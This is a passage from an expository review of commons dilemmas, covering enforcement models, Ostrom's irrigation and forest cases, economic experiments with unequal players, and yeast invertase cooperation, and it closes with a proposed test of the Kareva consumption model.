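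In *Managing ecological thresholds of a risky commons*, Sarkar (2023) added predators to a fishery with the same inspections and fines. With weak enforcement and moderate growth, the fish and the share of law-abiding users rose and fell indefinitely. Stronger enforcement ended the cycles, but a slow-growing stock again ran out despite full compliance.

These models include fines for violators but no payment for the inspectors. *The paradigm of tax-reward and tax-punishment strategies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) deals with this cost by taxing every user. In one version of its model, the revenue is split equally among those who obey. In the other, it pays for punishing violators, who share the penalty equally.

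The reward version can produce full compliance without any fines. With a growth rate of 0.6 and the values in the table, the tax must exceed about 0.042, the same threshold as for the expected fine in Chen and Szolnoki's model. Once everyone obeys, each user gets the whole tax back, while a violator would lose the refund. A $90 tax on each of Dawes's ten players, divided among the cooperators, would solve the problem of the $900 bill in the same way.

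The punishment version can sustain full compliance with a much smaller tax than the reward version, because a lone violator bears the whole penalty. With a thousand users, the necessary tax is a thousandth as large. But when there are many violators, they split the penalty, so a tax that could sustain compliance may be too small to bring it about. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, either all users end up obeying or only some do, depending on the starting conditions. Neither punishment nor reward saves a slow-growing resource.

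Rewards also do well in the model in *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). Players meet the same partner repeatedly and respond to what that partner did last, while an outside institution rewards cooperators whose partners defect and fines defectors whose partners cooperate. If the reward paid when the resource is depleted is large enough, it prevents complete collapse from every starting strategy, whatever the fine. The resource may still remain partly depleted or oscillate, however, and Mandal and colleagues warn that rewards alone "may be insufficient". The institution funds the rewards, and the players do not decide whether to fund the institution.

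### Punishing a few defectors at a time

*Escaping the tragedy of the commons through targeted punishment* (Johnson, 2015) addresses the difficulty of punishing many violators at once. Its model has 200 players, roughly the number of countries in the world, who differ in how much they want to defect. The first is slightly inclined to cooperate, the second is indifferent, and each later player wants to defect more than the one before, up to a strength of 1 for the last. Each cooperator has a punishing capacity π, and the cooperators divide their total capacity equally among the players they hold at fault.

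If cooperators punish every defector, they can usually maintain cooperation that already exists. Starting it is harder, because a few punishers have to spread their capacity over almost two hundred defectors. Under Johnson's "single file" rule, a defector is at fault only if the player just before them in the order cooperates. The cooperators can then concentrate on one player, who soon gives in and helps punish the next.

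If players always choose the option with the higher payoff, punishing everyone requires a π of about 0.87, by Johnson's formula, to spread cooperation from the first player to all the others. The single file rule requires only about 0.01.

Johnson's players also make mistakes, at a rate that varies between simulations. In about 12 percent of the combinations of punishing capacity and error rate that Johnson tried, players could maintain cooperation but could not reach it one player at a time. This fell to just over 3 percent under a rule that held players at fault in groups of ten, moving to the next group once at least 80 percent of the previous one was cooperating.

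Johnson also varied how much the players differed while keeping their average inclination the same. Targeted punishment could work even when all the players were alike, but some variation helped. So you can't tell how much punishment a group needs from its average inclination alone. Variation gives the punishers an easy place to start in Johnson's model, but it gives the greediest type a chance to take over in the Kareva model.

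The model doesn't include a resource that could run out while the punishers work through the line. Punishers in the model also lose nothing by punishing, although Johnson acknowledges that they usually would lose something and that punishing is itself a form of cooperation.

### Small fines and many watchers

People who share real commons have found ways to pay for enforcement. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom describes irrigation communities around Valencia, Spain, where farmers pay guards called ditch-riders to patrol the canals. The farmers also elect the guards' supervisor, who must farm land on the same canal and can lose the job for allocating water unfairly. Much of the monitoring takes no extra effort, because a farmer waiting for water can easily see whether the farmer ahead is taking too long.

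Records of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought roughly two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. The supervising official received two-thirds of each fine and the accuser one-third. The fines were "a few pennies at the most", although the rules allowed much larger ones.

Ostrom estimates that the town's roughly 1,000 irrigators had about 25,000 opportunities a year to steal water, and the books record about 200 thefts, or 0.8 percent of those opportunities. Guards must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would be only about 3 percent. In Chen and Szolnoki's model, such small fines would deter theft only if the stolen water was worth less than the fine. Yet Ostrom notes that a farmer could sometimes lose a great deal by waiting for a legal turn, so the fines alone probably do not explain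 the compliance.

Her explanation is that most people will follow a rule as long as they believe most others do. Frequent inspection gives them reason to believe it, and an offender who receives a small fine learns that others who cheat are likely to be caught too. A large fine on someone who had broken the rule once in desperation might cause resentment instead. Sanctions in these commons therefore usually started low and rose for repeated or serious offences. None of the cases she studied fit grim trigger, in which one violation ends cooperation for good.

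Japanese villages followed the same pattern in their common forests and meadows. Many hired "detectives", who patrolled on horseback in pairs and could demand cash and saké from occasional offenders for their own enjoyment. The village confiscated the illegal harvest and charged a fine for the return of tools and horses. The worst offenders risked ostracism or banishment. One detective found thirty people, including heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day because they thought the headman had set the date too late for their vegetables. Their fine was a donation to the village school.

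These payments help answer an old objection to users enforcing the rules, which is that the punisher bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. In Castellón the accuser received part of the fine, and in Japan the detective got the saké. Users who watch their neighbours also learn whether it is safe to keep following the rules.

Kareva and colleagues cite the Spanish and Japanese cases as examples of punishment preventing overuse, but the fines in those cases were small, which fits poorly with their conclusion that punishment must be severe. This is probably because the over-consumers in their model cannot change, so a fine has to outweigh the whole growth advantage of over-consumption, whereas a farmer in Castellón who took water out of turn could wait their turn the next time. Two-thirds of those fined in a year did not appear in the fine book again, though the books cannot show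 whether the fine was the reason.

Theoretical support for starting with low sanctions is mixed. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) simulated individuals who could punish others for contributing less than the punisher considered acceptable. Strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment when the population had a spatial structure. Ostrom's cases also can't establish whether starting with low sanctions works better, because she chose commons that had lasted, and others with equally mild fines may have failed.

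## Experiments with unequal consumers

In the effort game, a limit on a user's effort changes nothing unless it is below the effort that would earn that user the most. Costs do matter, so experimenters who want unequal players must choose how the players will differ. Players can differ in endowment (how much they have to invest), in outside option (what they earn by leaving the resource alone) or in productivity (how much the group gains from each unit they contribute). They could also differ in consumption rate, the inherited trait in the Kareva model. Results about one of these differences are weak evidence about the others.

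### Unequal endowments

James Walker, Roy Gardner and Elinor Ostrom designed the standard laboratory version of the common-pool game, which Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2002) describe in *Appropriating the Commons*. Eight players divide their tokens between a private account and a shared resource. A token earns 5 points in the private account and 23 − *X*/4 points in the resource, where *X* is the total that all eight have invested there. Investing a token in the resource therefore earns (72 − *X*)/4 points more than keeping it.

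This is the effort game with *A* equal to 72. In equilibrium each player invests 72/9, or 8 tokens, for a total of 64. The group would gain the most from the resource with a total of 36, and in equilibrium it gains only about 40 percent of that maximum. In the original experiments, players had either 10 or 25 tokens each, and the total they invested was close to the equilibrium.

Milam and Monaco (2026), in *Endowment Inequality in Common Pool Resource Games*, put players with 10 and 25 tokens in the same group. They recruited 64 students, who played in groups of eight. Each group played 20 rounds in which every member had 10 tokens, 20 in which every member had 25, and 20 in which four members had 10 and four had 25. The order of the three versions varied. Theory predicts that every player will invest 8 tokens in all three.

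| Players | Average investment |
|---|---|
| Everyone has 10 tokens | 7.02 |
| Everyone has 25 tokens | 8.65 |
| Mixed group, players with 10 | 5.68 |
| Mixed group, players with 25 | 10.99 |
| Mixed group, all players | 8.34 |

The prediction is nearly right for the average member of a mixed group but wrong for both kinds of member. A stricter test of the average user would compare the mixed groups with groups whose members all had 17.5 tokens, but the experiment included no such groups.

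If the other seven players invest the averages in the table, the payoff formula gives a player with 10 tokens a best reply of 5.5, almost exactly what these players chose. For a player with 25 tokens the best reply is about 8.2, so the better-endowed players invested nearly 3 tokens too many. This reduced their own earnings, which averaged 139 points a round, by only about 2 points. It reduced the earnings of players with 10 tokens by more, to 57 points a round instead of the 66 they would have earned in equilibrium.

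Milam and Monaco had considered whether inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal earnings, would change the outcome. Economists usually assume that people mind earning less than others more than they mind earning more. Under that assumption, players with small endowments should invest more than the others, but they invested less. Milam and Monaco suggest that the better-endowed players may have felt entitled to more, or wanted to stay ahead, but their experiment could not test either idea.

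Mistakes may also explain part of the gap. A player who picks a number at random will invest an average of 5 tokens out of 10, or 12.5 out of 25. When everyone has 25 tokens, such mistakes raise the total and give the more careful players a reason to cut back. In a mixed group, the players with 10 tokens do much of the cutting back.

### Unequal outside options

Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2002), in *Economic inequality and burden-sharing in the provision of local environmental quality*, ran their experiment in three rural areas of Colombia where people depend on local forests. They recruited 120 villagers in groups of eight. In each round, a villager decided how many of 8 months to spend collecting firewood instead of doing other work. Collecting firewood caused erosion, which made the water worse for everyone.

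In ten of the groups, other work paid everyone 30 a month. In the remaining five, it paid 20 to six members and 60 to the other two, so the average was still 30. The wage a villager gives up is a cost of collecting firewood. In the effort game, two groups with the same average cost put the same pressure on the resource, as long as everyone stays active.

The design preserves this result even though everyone in the unequal groups is predicted to choose one of the limits, 0 or 8 months. Without the limits, the formula would give about 9.1 months of collecting for each low-wage villager and −3.4 for each high-wage villager. The limits lower the first figure to 8 and raise the second to 0. These changes cancel exactly across the group, so the predicted total is 48 months in both kinds of group.

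| Average months collecting firewood | Predicted | Rounds 6–8, no talking | Rounds 7–9, with talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal wages | 6 | 4.39 | 3.62 |
| Unequal wages, low-wage villagers | 8 | 4.13 | 3.04 |
| Unequal wages, high-wage villagers | 0 | 2.46 | 2.47 |
| Unequal wages, everyone | 6 | 3.71 | 2.90 |

All the groups did better than predicted, and the unequal groups collected less firewood than the equal ones, so the average wage alone was not enough to predict the pressure on the forest. As Olson would have expected, the high-wage villagers, who had the better alternative, used the forest less, though mostly out of self-interest. Cardenas and colleagues measured how much each villager gave up through restraint by comparing their earnings with the most they could have earned, given what the others did. Before the groups could talk, low-wage villagers gave up about 74 points a round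 and high-wage villagers about 7. By the end of the rounds with talking, the figures were 139 and 18.

Part of this difference comes from the design. A low-wage villager's best reply was nearly always 8 months, the maximum allowed, so any other choice counts as restraint, even if it was a mistake. Cardenas and colleagues argue that if villagers were simply confused, their deviations from the best reply would average zero. That argument fails when the best reply is the maximum, because mistakes can then only fall below it. High-wage villagers also had much less to give up, since their best reply before they could talk to each other was about 2.3 months.

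Low-wage villagers still held back more when restraint is measured as a share of each group's best reply, which is a fairer comparison. When the groups could talk, low-wage villagers collected 62 percent less than their best reply, and high-wage villagers 36 percent less than theirs. The low-wage villagers' collecting also fell when the groups began to talk, which confusion would not explain.

Cardenas and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to common-pool resources. In their experiment, clean water is a public good, and the firewood one villager collects does not reduce the amount available to others.

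### Talking and punishing

Users who differ may each prefer a different way of dividing a resource, as the shrimpers in Texas did. Hackett, Schlager and Walker (1994), in *The role of communication in resolving commons dilemmas*, tested whether talking still helps when players have unequal endowments. In one version, they assigned the endowments at random and told everyone what the others had. In another, players got their endowments through an auction, again with full information. In the third, they assigned the endowments at random and gave players incomplete information, which differed from one player to the next.

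Hackett and colleagues expected a conflict over shares that could cause self-governance to fail. Cardenas and colleagues nevertheless cite Hackett's study as evidence that face-to-face communication increases cooperation. However, De Geest and Kingsley (2020), in *Inequality and Peer Punishment in a Common-pool Resource Experiment*, describe the evidence on voting and communication among players with unequal endowments as mixed.

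Talking and punishment can work partly because people differ in their motives, even if their endowments are equal. Falk and colleagues model groups in which some players care only about money, while others cooperate if their partners do and will pay to punish those who don't. If nobody can punish, the selfish players determine the outcome, because the others stop holding back once they see someone taking too much. If punishment is possible, the others can deter the selfish players from taking too much, so the same group can conserve a resource it would otherwise overuse.

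De Geest and Kingsley studied punishment in groups of four. Each player had 50 experimental dollars, or two had 40 and two had 60. In equilibrium every player would take 40 from the resource, whatever their endowment, and the best total was 100. In an equal group, there was one obvious way to reach 100, with each player taking 25. An unequal group had three:

- Everyone takes 25.

- Players take amounts in proportion to their endowments, 20 and 30.

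- Players with 40 take 29 and players with 60 take 21, which gives everyone the same earnings.

In half of the groups, players could pay 1 to reduce another player's earnings by 3. They could see how much each player had taken but not that player's endowment. The table gives averages per player over 15 rounds, with the cost of punishment already subtracted from earnings.

| | Taken, no punishment | Taken, with punishment | Earned, no punishment | Earned, with punishment |
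|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal endowments | 33.1 | 29.5 | 103.8 | 80.9 |
| Unequal endowments | 31.8 | 28.8 | 105.9 | 100.8 |

Punishment reduced overuse by a similar amount in equal and unequal groups, but it was much more expensive in the equal groups. In the last eight rounds, when players had more experience, among groups that could punish, the unequal ones earned 104 each and the equal ones 92.

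De Geest and Kingsley favour the explanation that inequality gave the players something to agree on. Players with 40 took about 29, the amount that would equalise earnings, and those with 60 took a similar amount. Players directed most of their punishment at anyone who took so much that they must have had the larger endowment. But the players with 60 did not go down to 21, and they still earned more than the others.

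This is evidence against the idea that inequality always makes agreement harder, but the inequality was mild. There were only eight groups of each kind, and earnings varied widely among the equal groups with punishment, so a few quarrelsome groups could have shifted the average substantially. The amount taken is also a poor measure of how well a group did, because the two kinds of group took almost the same amount while one spent far more on punishment.

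### Unequal limits on a resource that regrows

In all of these games the resource resets each round. Nockur, Arndt and colleagues (2020), in *Collective choice fosters sustainable resource management in the presence of asymmetric opportunities*, used a resource that carries over. They put 248 people in groups of four, and whatever a group left behind doubled before the next round. In equal groups, each member could take up to a quarter of the stock. In unequal groups, two members could take up to a third and two up to a sixth, so the average limit was the same. The stock lasts if each member takes 12.5 percent on average.

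A purely selfish player would take the limit immediately. The reasoning is the same as in Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan's fishery. Each unit left in the stock doubles, so a player who can later take a third of the stock gets back only two-thirds of a unit, and one who can take a sixth gets back a third of a unit. If everyone took the limit immediately, the resource would be gone after one round.

Few groups came close to that. Over the first five of the six rounds, members of equal groups took an average of 13.2 percent of the stock, and members of unequal groups took 14.2 percent. This difference compounds over the rounds. After five rounds, a group whose members always averaged 13.2 percent would have 75 percent of its original stock, while a group whose members always averaged 14.2 percent would have 47 percent. The average limit alone would therefore not have been enough to predict how fast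 the stock declined.

These figures combine three ways of deciding. In one, each member chose alone. In another, each member proposed an amount and everyone took the median proposal. In the third, members voted on plans for the whole group and chose individually if no plan won a majority. When members chose alone, those with the higher limit took about 5 percentage points more than those with the lower one. The median rule removed the difference, mainly because members with the higher limit took 4 points less than when they chose alone. Under majority voting they took 2 points less. The average for members with the lower limit changed little.

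Nockur and colleagues expected these rules to help unequal groups more than equal ones, but found no clear evidence of that. The rules helped both kinds of group, but did not guarantee that the resource would last. Five groups exhausted it before the last round under majority voting, compared with two when members chose alone.

Limits on extraction are the closest thing in these experiments to differing consumption rates. But they only cap what a person can take, and most people took much less.

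### Endowment and productivity together

In 2019, Hauser, Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak varied endowment and productivity in repeated public goods games. They found that if players differ in productivity, the group does best when the more productive players have the larger endowments. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026), Wang, Hilbe and Zhang repeated and extended the work with more than 1,600 participants.

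The linear game is the public goods game for *n* players, except that each player *i* has a separate endowment *e*ᵢ and a separate multiplier *p*ᵢ, called productivity. If everyone contributes everything, each player receives

*W* = (*p*₁*e*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*e*ₙ)/*n*.

A player who contributes nothing in one round keeps *e*ᵢ but loses *p*ᵢ*e*ᵢ/*n* from the shared total. Under grim trigger, that player then receives only *e*ᵢ in every later round. Full contribution is therefore an equilibrium if, for every player, the discount rate *r* satisfies

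*r* < (*W* − *e*ᵢ)/[*e*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ/*n*)].

This is the same condition as for the herders, with *W* as the reward and *e*ᵢ as the punishment. It cannot hold if any player's endowment is larger than *W*, however patient the players are, because that player would do better without cooperation.

Wang and colleagues used pairs of players with a total endowment of 48 and an average productivity of 1.6. Unequal endowments were 36 and 12. Where the two players' productivities differ, the table uses assumed values of 1.9 and 1.3, which average 1.6. "Aligned" means that the more productive player has the larger endowment, and "misaligned" means that this player has the smaller one.

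| Version | Payoff to each if both give everything | Discount rate must be below | Share of endowments contributed in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 38.4 | 3.0 | About 70% |
| Unequal productivity | 38.4 | 1.7 | About 70% |
| Unequal, aligned | 42.0 | 3.3 | About 70% |
| Unequal endowments | 38.4 | 0.33 | Significantly lower |
| Unequal, misaligned | 34.8 | Impossible | About 55% |

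The rounds were only minutes apart, so impatience can hardly have mattered. But a player who doubts that the partner will keep cooperating also gives less weight to later rounds, and a higher limit leaves more room for such doubts. People contributed most in the three versions with high limits. Both players contributed their whole endowment in 43.5 percent of rounds when endowment and productivity were aligned, and in 18.3 percent when they were misaligned.

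Average endowment and average productivity are the same in all five versions, but the best possible payoff, *W*, ranges from 34.8 to 42. *W* equals average endowment times average productivity, plus the covariance between endowment and productivity, which measures whether players who are high on one trait tend to be high on the other. The product of the averages is 38.4, and the covariance is 3.6 when the traits are aligned and −3.6 when they are misaligned.

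Giving the more productive player the larger endowment no longer helped when Wang and colleagues changed how contributions turned into rewards. In their threshold game, each player received 20 if the pair contributed at least half of what it could, and nothing otherwise. Pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often and earned less than pairs with equal endowments, whether or not the larger endowment went to the more productive player.

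The players had difficulty agreeing on shares. Suppose both are equally productive and have 36 and 12, so they need to contribute 24 between them. If they contribute equal amounts, the poorer player gives up everything. If they contribute equal proportions, the richer player pays 18 and the poorer one 6. Either plan is an equilibrium, and each player can think the plan they prefer is fair. Many pairs contributed too much or too little in the early rounds. In groups of four, aligned inequality again produced the largest gains in the linear game, while both forms of inequality reduced earnings in the threshold game.

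Players in these experiments also could not choose their partners. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes an experiment with 336 people who differed in endowment and productivity, half of whom could choose their partners. As Wang and colleagues summarise the result, productive people preferred to play with one another, so an arrangement that raises the group's total can also widen the gap between its members.

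### Fast growth and efficient growth

Microbes can consume sugar at different rates because their metabolisms differ. A cell's growth rate is roughly its rate of sugar uptake multiplied by its yield, the amount of growth it gets from each unit of sugar. Yield tends to fall as uptake rises. For example, cells that ferment sugar can process it quickly but extract much less energy from each molecule than cells that break it down completely by respiration.

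In 2001, Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer described this trade-off as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a large population has one unit of sugar per cell, and the cells share it in proportion to their uptake rates. Efficient cells take up 1 unit per hour and turn each unit into 3 units of growth. Wasteful cells take up 5 units per hour and turn each unit into 1 unit of growth.

| | Among efficient cells | Among wasteful cells |
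|---|---|---|
| **An efficient cell grows by** | 3 | 0.6 |
| **A wasteful cell grows by** | 5 | 1 |

The payoffs are in the order of a prisoner's dilemma for two reasons. First, wasteful cells grow faster when there is plenty of sugar, at 5 units per hour compared with 3, but get less growth from each unit of sugar. Second, a cell that saves sugar leaves most of it for its competitors.

The payoffs would change if efficient cells could keep the sugar they save, or if sugar were sometimes too scarce for fast uptake to help. MacLean and Gudelj tested the conflict in 2006 with two yeast strains that used glucose differently. The strains could coexist, or one could exclude the other, depending on how the environment was structured in space and time. Fast uptake has a lasting advantage in an environment that stays well mixed and rich in sugar, but each type can have the advantage in turn when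 sugar alternates between plentiful and scarce.

### A mixture that outgrows pure cooperators

MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, studied yeast that differ in what they contribute. Yeast can take up sucrose directly, but only slowly and inefficiently. Some cells release invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into glucose and fructose outside the cell, where neighbouring cells can also use these sugars. Biologists therefore call the producers cooperators and the non-producers cheats.

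To measure how much making invertase reduces fitness, MacLean and colleagues grew the two strains together on a little glucose and no sucrose, so that producers made the enzyme without any benefit. Non-producers had a 4 percent fitness advantage. On sucrose, a pure population of producers grew at 0.56 doublings per hour, compared with 0.46 for pure non-producers. On these figures, producing invertase looks like ordinary cooperation, since it puts the individual at a disadvantage and helps the group.

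MacLean and colleagues mixed the strains in different proportions on plates of 2 percent sucrose and counted the cells once the sugar was gone. The count was highest when both strains were present, although one would expect a population of only producers to do best.

They used a model of yeast metabolism to find out why, and it pointed to three conditions that all had to hold:

1. Cells waste glucose when it is abundant. If nearly all the cells are producers, they release glucose in a short, high burst, and cells burn through it inefficiently. With 20 percent non-producers, the burst is lower and lasts longer, so the same sugar supports more growth.

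2. Producers make more enzyme than they need. They adjust production to the amount of glucose around them and not to the amount of sucrose, so they continue to pay for invertase after the sucrose has run out.

3. The population is not perfectly mixed, so some cells get much more of the burst than others.

When MacLean and colleagues removed any one of these conditions from the model, pure producers did best again. They tested two of the conditions in the laboratory. The advantage of the mixture disappeared at a very low sucrose concentration, where cells hardly waste any glucose, and returned at an intermediate concentration. It also disappeared in well-shaken flasks. They could not easily test the condition about excess enzyme, because that would require yeast that match their enzyme production to the sucrose available.

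The payoff table shows how little it takes to produce this result. Suppose that cells meet in random pairs and a share *x* of them cooperate. The average payoff is

*x*²R + *x*(1 − *x*)(S + T) + (1 − *x*)²P.

Full cooperation is not the best mix if S + T is greater than 2R. Biologists often model invertase with the snowdrift game, a version of Chicken in which two drivers are blocked by snow. Clearing the road is worth *b* to each driver and takes effort *c* in total, which they split equally if both shovel. R is then *b* − *c*/2, T is *b* and S is *b* − *c*. Both 2R and S + T equal 2*b* − *c*, so the simple game lies exactly on the boundary. If two cooperators waste anything by working together, some mixture of cooperators and defectors does better than cooperators alone.

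Selection does not lead to the best mixture, however. Producers grow faster than non-producers when they are rare and more slowly when they are common. MacLean and colleagues estimated that the two would grow equally fast when producers made up about 38 percent of better-mixed cultures and 46 percent of poorly mixed ones. In their model, a population at this balance does better than one made up entirely of producers, but worse than one with the ideal proportions.

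Rare producers do well because they keep some of the sugar they make. *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* describes an experiment by Gore and colleagues in which this preferential access allowed producers to survive alongside cheats. According to *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast*, producers also increase when cells are sparse on a plate, because most non-producers are too far away to share the sugar, but non-producers outcompete them when cells are dense. The burden of making the enzyme also depends on conditions. The same paper reports a burden of only 0.35 percent, less than a tenth of the figure that MacLean and colleagues found.

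It is unclear how often this conflict occurs outside the laboratory. MacLean and colleagues report that about 10 percent of yeast strains do not secrete invertase. But in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, Bozdag and Greig (2014) examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them produced it. They suggest that differences in invertase production may reflect how much sucrose is available locally. For example, three strains from sucrose-rich nectar had extra copies of the invertase gene and made more of the enzyme.

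### What would test the Kareva model

None of these experiments tests the Kareva model directly. The human players could change how much they took from one round to the next. The experimenters also fixed the number of players of each kind, so heavy users could not destroy the resource by multiplying, as they do in the model.

Yeast do inherit their strategies and multiply, but the two invertase strains differ in how much sugar they release for others. They also lived on a single supply of sucrose that was never replenished. The results still bear on the Kareva model's assumption that an over-consumer's growth advantage over an under-consumer is the same however common each type is. The advantage of yeast that produce no invertase shrinks as they spread and eventually reverses, so a growth law with a constant advantage would wrongly predict that they take over completely.

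Another microbe, the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, comes closer to the model's prediction of collapse. Its cells cooperate to build structures that release spores. Rankin and colleagues describe cheats that do not help build the structure but produce more spores than other cells. These cheats can spread until the structure fails and the population dies out. This is evolutionary suicide, although the cheats destroy a product of cooperation rather than overconsuming a stock of food.

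A direct test would need at least two strains with different, stable consumption rates, growing on a resource that has a steady inflow and that the cells partly restore. The experimenter would count each strain repeatedly as the resource declined. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the numbers of heavy and light consumers, the original growth law predicts that

ln(*x*₁/*x*₂)

rises in a straight line with a slope of *r*(*c*₁ − *c*₂), even when the resource is almost gone. Under the self-regulating variant, the slope is *r*(*c*₁ − *c*₂)(1 − *N*/(*kz*)), so the line flattens as crowding increases and turns downwards once *N* exceeds *kz*. Counting the strains could therefore distinguish the two laws before the population either collapsed or settled down.
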